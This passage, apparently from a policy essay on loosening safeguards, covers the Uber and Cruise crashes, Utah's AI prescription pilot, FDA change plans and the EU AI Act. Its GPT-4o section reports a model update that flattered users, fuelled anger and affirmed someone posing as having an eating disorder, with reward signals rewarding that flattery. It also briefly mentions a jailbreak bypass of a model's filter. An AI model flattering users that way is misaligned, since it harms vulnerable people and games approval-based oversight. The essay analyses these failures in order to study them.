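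All this left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, and Uber hardly checked whether operators were watching the road. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and with so few checks they probably missed many more. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine.

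The NTSB attributes such lapses partly to automation complacency, people's tendency to watch an automated system less closely when it seldom fails. The safeguard therefore tends to weaken as the car improves, so a long record without accidents may be a reason to check the operators more often.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The table shows how an Uber car travelling at about 44 mph responded.

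| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the system plans to steer around it |
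| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, and the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds, and the system starts to slow the car gently |

Uber had not designed the system to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her.

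The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. In Volvo's simulations, the factory-installed braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors. A second operator might not have prevented the crash, since that person could have been looking at the laptop, but the driver would have been much less likely to watch television with a colleague beside her.

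Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it tested on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and alerted a supervisor. Uber had also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and removed the one-second wait. It reported no increase in false alarms, at least at the lower speed. So within nine months Uber had found ways around the technical problems that had led it to weaken the car's emergency braking.

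### Cruise and its regulators

In 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides only on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (*Resolution TL-19137*). That December, Cruise asked to operate throughout the city at all hours. The CPUC granted the request on 10 August 2023 (*Resolution TL-19145*).

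The Commission's staff mainly assessed whether Cruise had submitted a complete and reasonable plan for keeping passengers safe. The city's transport agencies wanted the Commission to consider how the cars had performed. Between late May and December 2022, the city learned from emergency calls that driverless cars, most of them Cruise's, had stopped unexpectedly in traffic 92 times. Some had blocked buses or a fire engine, and one had run over a fire hose. The city asked the Commission to keep the cars out of the centre and off the streets at peak hours, and to expand the service in steps.

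The city also asked for better data. Companies did not have to report unplanned stops, and the operating data they did file was public only in redacted form. Emergency calls were a poor substitute, because nobody knew what share of the stops they covered. The staff decided that the city's objections did not qualify as a formal protest. The Commission left further reporting for later and loosened the restriction before it had a way to count a harm it knew about. Refusing also had a real downside, since the Commission had 39 letters supporting Cruise, several of them from disability groups.

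On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car's software treated this as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She was seriously injured. Cruise cars had previously driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, which rules out only an injury rate above about one in 1.7 million miles. Cruise also had hardly any chance over those miles to learn how its cars behave after hitting someone.

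The August decision may have had little to do with the crash. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) notes that Cruise could already offer free driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, so the same car could have been at the same junction in July, before the decision. Permission to charge gave Cruise a reason to run more cars, but the case is stronger evidence about monitoring than about the expansion.

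Cruise's cameras recorded the whole event, but that information did not reliably reach the officials who could suspend the cars. According to a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise filed with the Commission (Cruise, 2024), more than 100 employees had been told that the car dragged the woman by the time Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Those who briefed officials did not mention the dragging because they planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Meanwhile, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact.

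California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues a separate permit for driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. A regulator that relies on a company's reports can detect only what the company both notices and explains. If Cruise noticed every serious crash but clearly explained only half of them, its regulator would detect only that half, and the crashes it missed would probably include the most embarrassing ones.

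Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. However, the firm interviewed no regulators and could not establish which video the department had seen. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that the review barely covers dealings between the two companies. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with an account of bad connections and poor judgement.

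OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise paused its driverless service in every city and that its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the primary one "had been holding sycophancy in check".

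An update that April added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery. Nobody decided to remove this safeguard, apparently because nobody had been treating the signal as a safeguard.

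Before release, OpenAI's model did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it. The company released the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

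Users' approval is a particularly bad way to monitor for flattery, because flattery tends to increase approval, so the harm can look like success instead of merely going unnoticed. The bank would have the same problem if it judged its agent by customers' ratings, since an agent that granted every refund would probably get excellent ones.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and received them. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company has not estimated how many of them the update harmed.

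By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over behavioural problems even when the evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good.

The testers may have had similar doubts about other updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI did not state in its account how often this happened, so their unease may be weaker evidence than it seems in hindsight. A vague doubt probably didn't justify cancelling the update, but it did justify a delay of a few days while someone worked out what felt wrong and wrote a test for it.

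### Expansions that have gone better

We chose these three cases because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often loosening leads to harm. For comparison, on the day the CPUC approved Cruise's expansion, *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) allowed Waymo, a competing driverless car company, to operate throughout San Francisco on much the same terms. Both companies had submitted complete safety plans, so the requirement to submit one did not distinguish them.

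Waymo's record since then has been much better. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injuries. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and estimates of how often human drivers crash are uncertain because people don't report every crash. Even so, the differences are large, and the service had been expanding for years.

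A system with a good overall record can still have a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses about 20 times since the start of the school year, including several times after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The district's buses had cameras, so the authorities did not have to rely on the company to find the problem, as they had with Cruise.

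### Drift and normalisation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed one explanation for why organisations ease restrictions too soon. The book is about the space shuttle that broke up after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design allowed for no such damage. The shuttles kept returning safely, so engineers and managers came to accept some damage as normal, and then more. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody had to break a rule, because the group's idea of an acceptable risk had changed.

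San Francisco's stalled cars fit this description fairly well, because the Commission acknowledged the problem and approved the expansion anyway. But the dragging came from a different fault. Uber fits less well, because it seldom looked at what its operators were doing, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied had examined the damaged seals and explained them away. OpenAI had grown used to discussing sycophancy without testing for it, but there is no sign that it saw the problem getting worse and accepted it.

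In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a slower process, in which people at work keep adjusting what they do to save money and effort. These adjustments tend to move the organisation towards the boundary of safe operation, and nobody knows exactly where that is until an accident happens. Overlapping protections make the boundary harder to see, because removing one usually has no visible effect while the others still work.

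Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking in its self-driving test cars, delayed its own braking and removed the second operator, each time for a reason that made sense on its own. The cars drove for months without a disaster, until one killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road while the remaining operator was watching television. Changing one safeguard at a time is normally good practice, but it would not have revealed the danger, because each change seemed harmless while an attentive operator could compensate. Uber needed to ask what would happen if the operator failed too.

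The GPT-4o update resembles a compressed version of the same process, with several harmless-looking changes released together. Cruise's expansion does not fit this pattern, because the Commission decided on it in public and, Transport Topics reports, postponed the vote twice amid growing opposition.

### Commercial pressure and adversaries

Commercial pressure is easiest to see at Uber, which wanted more cars on the road, and at Cruise, whose executives felt "under siege" from bad publicity while trying to expand. OpenAI mentions no deadline in its account, although a company has an obvious interest in releasing a model that users like. But Waymo also wanted to expand, so pressure alone cannot explain why some expansions fail. It better explains why the mistakes tend to be toward fewer safeguards, since Uber, for example, had a business reason to remove an operator but none to add one.

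None of the three cases involved adversaries who adapted to a looser limit. The closest parallel is the training of GPT-4o, which reinforced whatever earned a high score, including flattery once the scoring began to reward it. The evidence that adversaries matter comes from elsewhere, such as the bypass that Amazon's researchers found within days of Fable 5's launch. Because adversaries matter, AI developers can learn only so much from driverless cars. Pedestrians do not study a robotaxi's weaknesses and share them online, so Waymo's millions of safe miles are weak evidence of how a cybersecurity filter would perform after its developer relaxed it.

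### Crediting the system for what its safeguard prevented

A safeguard that works looks unnecessary because little harm gets past it. Suppose the bank's agent attempts 40 harmful actions a month and the employee who checks its work stops 36 of them. The other four reach customers. If the bank concludes from those four that the agent rarely causes harm and removes the employee, all 40 will reach customers. To judge the agent, the bank has to count the actions the employee stopped as well as those that got through.

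Uber removed the second operator from its test cars because it thought of that person as a note-taker, and a tablet could take over the notes. It did not argue that the cars' record, much of it built up with two people on board, made the second person unnecessary. The NTSB pointed out that the second operator had also helped watch the road, and that their presence had reminded the driver to pay attention. OpenAI made a similar mistake with its primary reward signal, which had been preventing flattery as a side effect. The error hardly applies to Cruise, whose cars were already driving all over the city without charging fares.

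Organisations can lose a safeguard without weighing the risk of removing it. Before Uber reassigned the second operator's job, it could have asked the operators how often that person had spotted a hazard or told the driver to put down a phone. It could also have used its own logs, because operators who took over from the system marked on the tablet whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. A count of those takeovers would have shown how much the cars still depended on people, which the list of 37 crashes and incidents could not.

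## Pilots whose steps are agreed in advance with a regulator

Uber did not need permission to remove the second operator from its test cars. Some regulators now require a company to agree with them, before a pilot starts, how and when it will reduce its safeguards. The company can then try something the law would otherwise forbid or delay, and the regulator has a say in each step. How well this protects the public depends on the written terms and who collects the evidence.

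### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The New York startup Doctronic built the system. Patients prove who they are, photograph a pill bottle or its label, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The AI then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician.

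State law normally reserves this decision for licensed people. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office cannot relax a rule without the agency that regulates the industry. The Office therefore made the agreement together with the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which promised not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic. In return, Doctronic accepted three phases of review, which are set out in the contract the parties signed in October 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

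| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Some news reports described a stricter first phase than the contract requires. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* both reported that physicians would review 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The contract requires reviews for only 250 patients in total. The 192 drugs on its list fall into nine classes, so the reported rule would have meant 2,250 reviews. Under the actual rule, physicians may review little more than one patient per drug. Doctronic may intend to follow the stricter rule, but it could stop doing so without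 asking the state.

The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment. Doctronic also excluded injectables as a precaution, but hopes to add some later, such as diabetes drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Becker's lists pain management drugs as excluded, but the contract permits ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen. It also permits the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding.

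### What 250 patients can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no harmful error. By the rule of three, up to about 1 in 83 renewals could still contain one, even if the physicians would recognise every harmful error. If they would recognise only half, the upper limit is about 1 in 42. At 10,000 renewals a month, a rate of 1 in 83 would mean about 120 harmful renewals each month. The evidence about any one type of drug is weaker. If ten of the 250 patients take blood thinners, finding no errors in their renewals cannot rule out an error rate of one in four for those drugs.

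If the second phase reveals no problems, the overall limit would fall to about 1 in 417, but patients may already have taken the medicine by the time physicians read those cases. The third phase reveals problems more slowly. If 1 in 1,000 renewals is harmful and the AI handles 10,000 a month, a 5 percent sample would include a harmful renewal about every two months.

The contract lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a physician's opinion, but sets no score that Doctronic has to reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter of April 2026, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, adds that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two, again without giving a number. The parties fixed how many patients to review but not what the reviews must find, so their agreement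 falls short of a trigger.

The state can still hold the pilot back. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after launch, perhaps because the state held it there or because it had not yet reached 250 patients. But because the state's standard has no number attached, outsiders can't tell whether the state later lowers it.

### The first results

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97 percent of the renewals the AI recommended.

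That higher figure is biased upwards. The second physicians saw only the cases the first had objected to, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Doctronic could correct this by also sending the second physicians a random sample of the renewals the first approved.

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new rash, the physician might have had no way of knowing about it. A patient's medical records could expose some of these gaps, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make access to those records a condition of the pilot.

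About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated disagreements between its AI and its physicians as moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker might exploit, but the Office judged harm to typical users unlikely.

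Physicians thought 31 percent of the AI's referrals were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. When the Office published the results, it had welcomed caution in a new system and said of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen" (quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). Tuning would loosen a safeguard, and the earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about the tuned system. The contract provides for regular updates but doesn't require an altered system to return to phase one. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

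### The physicians' objections

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of it only after the launch, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share performance results with the board. The 11 signatories argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

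Officials refused the next day because physicians were still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address later phases, when the AI would act first and the board's clinical argument matters most. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives an example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache, and the clinician has to judge whether the drug is causing it.

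Doctronic had made the opposite case in its proposal the year before, arguing that physicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties had a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Patients who can't get a renewal may go without their medicine. Deciding between the two sides would require knowing the error rate of ordinary renewals, which the published results don't include. The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

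### Putting numbers in the agreement

Utah wrote at least one later agreement more precisely. In October 2026 it announced three more clinical pilots, including one in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two physicians will review every prescription at first. To move to the next phase, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss no patient who must not have the drug (a "hard stop"). In the last phase, physicians will review at least 10 percent of cases.

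These conditions are close to real triggers, but the parties still have to decide how to count. Doctronic's AI would fail a 95 percent test if only the first reviewer's approval counted (91 percent), but pass if either reviewer's approval were enough (97 percent). The rule about hard stops is also a weaker test when fewer unsuitable patients apply. If only 20 do and the AI catches them all, it could still miss up to 14 percent of such patients in the long run. Nolla could get a better estimate by submitting invented patients, as the bank does with its planted cases.

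Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. A draft law the state published on 24 November would restrict what counts as human review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed clinician would have to evaluate each result before the patient received it, so checking a sample or reviewing results afterwards would not qualify. Systems in phases two and three would then be legal only under an agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Patients could sue whoever controls such a system, which would give the company a financial reason not to loosen safeguards too early.

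### Approving changes before a company makes them

Utah can waive only its own rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the pilot. For AI devices that it does authorise, the FDA has a procedure for later changes like Doctronic's tuning.

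A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell a device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. The guidance asks for three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
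3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its software for detecting strokes in brain scans to work with another make of scanner, but allow it to release the new version only if that version still finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed test set.

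The company needs fresh approval for a change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It would generally need approval to make the system look for tumours as well, because that is a new purpose, or to lower the 95 percent mark, because that changes the plan. If Doctronic's system were under such a plan, Doctronic would have had to specify how far it could tune the system, and how it would test the result, before it saw how many referrals the physicians thought too cautious.

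The weakness is that the manufacturer runs the tests, and nobody outside the company routinely repeats them before an update goes out. The FDA can still inspect the company's records, and the company must report deaths and serious injuries that its devices may have caused.

### Staged permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. A company has to specify the roads, speeds and weather in which its cars will operate, and it needs the department's approval to go beyond them. The Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether the company may charge passengers.

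The department can suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Cruise's, but suspension is drastic and a regulator may hesitate to use it. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department instead asked the company to halve its active fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed. In April 2025 the department began revising its rules to provide for such intermediate steps, including limits on area, speed and fleet size, so that it would no longer have to rely on a company's cooperation.

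The revision also sets a minimum distance for each stage of testing, which is 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. This gives companies a definite target, but 50,000 miles without an injury rules out only injury rates above about one in 17,000 miles (by the rule of three), and human drivers injure people far less often than that. The mileage can expose common faults, but the department has to judge the risk of rare ones from other evidence.

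### Testing and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates pilots of systems it classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education or credit. The bank's refund agent probably wouldn't be high-risk, but an AI that decided who could have a loan would be. To test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market, a company must send the national authority a plan covering the test's aims, methods, participants, duration and monitoring. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may normally go ahead.

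A test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by another six. Participants generally have to give consent and can withdraw it. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so in effect these tests can only risk harms that somebody can undo. The authority can inspect the test, require changes, or stop it.

After release, the provider must follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial. This exception works much like the FDA's plans.

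These provisions were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products the EU already regulates, such as machinery. The testing rules appear to keep the original date. The monitoring duties cover only high-risk systems, so they will matter mainly from the 2027 and 2028 dates.

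### Who holds the data and the power to reverse

AI developers also have rules for their most capable models, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but they write these rules themselves. The table compares them with the four public arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the condition for loosening | Who holds the monitoring data | Who can order a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's pilot in Utah | Doctronic proposed the phases and the state agreed | Doctronic, which reports to the state monthly | The state, at any time and for any reason |
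| FDA change plans | The manufacturer proposes and the FDA approves | The manufacturer, subject to inspection | The FDA |
| California's driverless permits | The department | The company, which reports crashes | The department |
| Real-world tests in the EU | The company proposes and the authority approves | The company, subject to inspection | The authority |
| Developers' own frameworks | The developer | The developer | The developer |

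In all five arrangements, the company holds most of the data and gains from a favourable reading of them. Doctronic will need fewer physicians if reviewers agree with its AI, and a driverless car company can carry more passengers if its crash reports look good. A regulator's power to reverse a decision does little good if the regulator doesn't hear about the harm, which is how Cruise kept its permit for three weeks after the dragging.

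Regulators can reduce this dependence by collecting some evidence themselves. Doctronic must tell patients how to complain directly to the Office. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI, but they send their concerns to Doctronic's physicians. If they also sent those concerns to the state, it would have a second source of evidence about the AI's mistakes that the company did not control.

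Outside control also has limits when the regulator wants the pilot to succeed. Utah's Office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, and it judges the results of the Doctronic pilot that it approved. Officials say the state has no financial interest in the outcome. That may well be true, but an agency can still find it embarrassing to cancel a project it has announced as a national first. The outside evaluators should help if they can publish results the Office dislikes.

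### Flexibility and outside control

Developers have a reasonable case for making these decisions themselves. They can tighten a filter the same day, and they often learn within weeks that they set it badly. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter two months after launch, and waiting for a regulator would have left harmless questions blocked for longer. Conditions written in advance can also measure the wrong thing. A rule that an AI must agree with physicians 95 percent of the time penalises it for disagreeing even when the physicians are wrong. Utah and Doctronic changed what data to collect after the pilot began, which a rigid contract would have prevented.

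The argument for outside control is that a company can rewrite its own conditions just when they become inconvenient. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to confirm first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself would make that assessment. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they still choose their own thresholds.

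Conditions agreed in advance can protect companies too. With an agreed standard for jailbreaks, Anthropic would have known what evidence was needed to end the suspension of Fable 5, though the standard might not have prevented the suspension.

Much of the disagreement concerns speed, and speed matters more for tightening than for loosening. A regulator could let a company tighten a safeguard at once and report it afterwards, but require the company to agree the conditions for loosening beforehand. For example, a bank's regulator could approve the bank's trigger of 6,000 clean tasks and 40 of 50 planted cases caught. The bank could then raise the agent's refund limit on the day it met the trigger, without another application. Somebody outside the bank should write the planted cases, since the bank would gain from making them easy.
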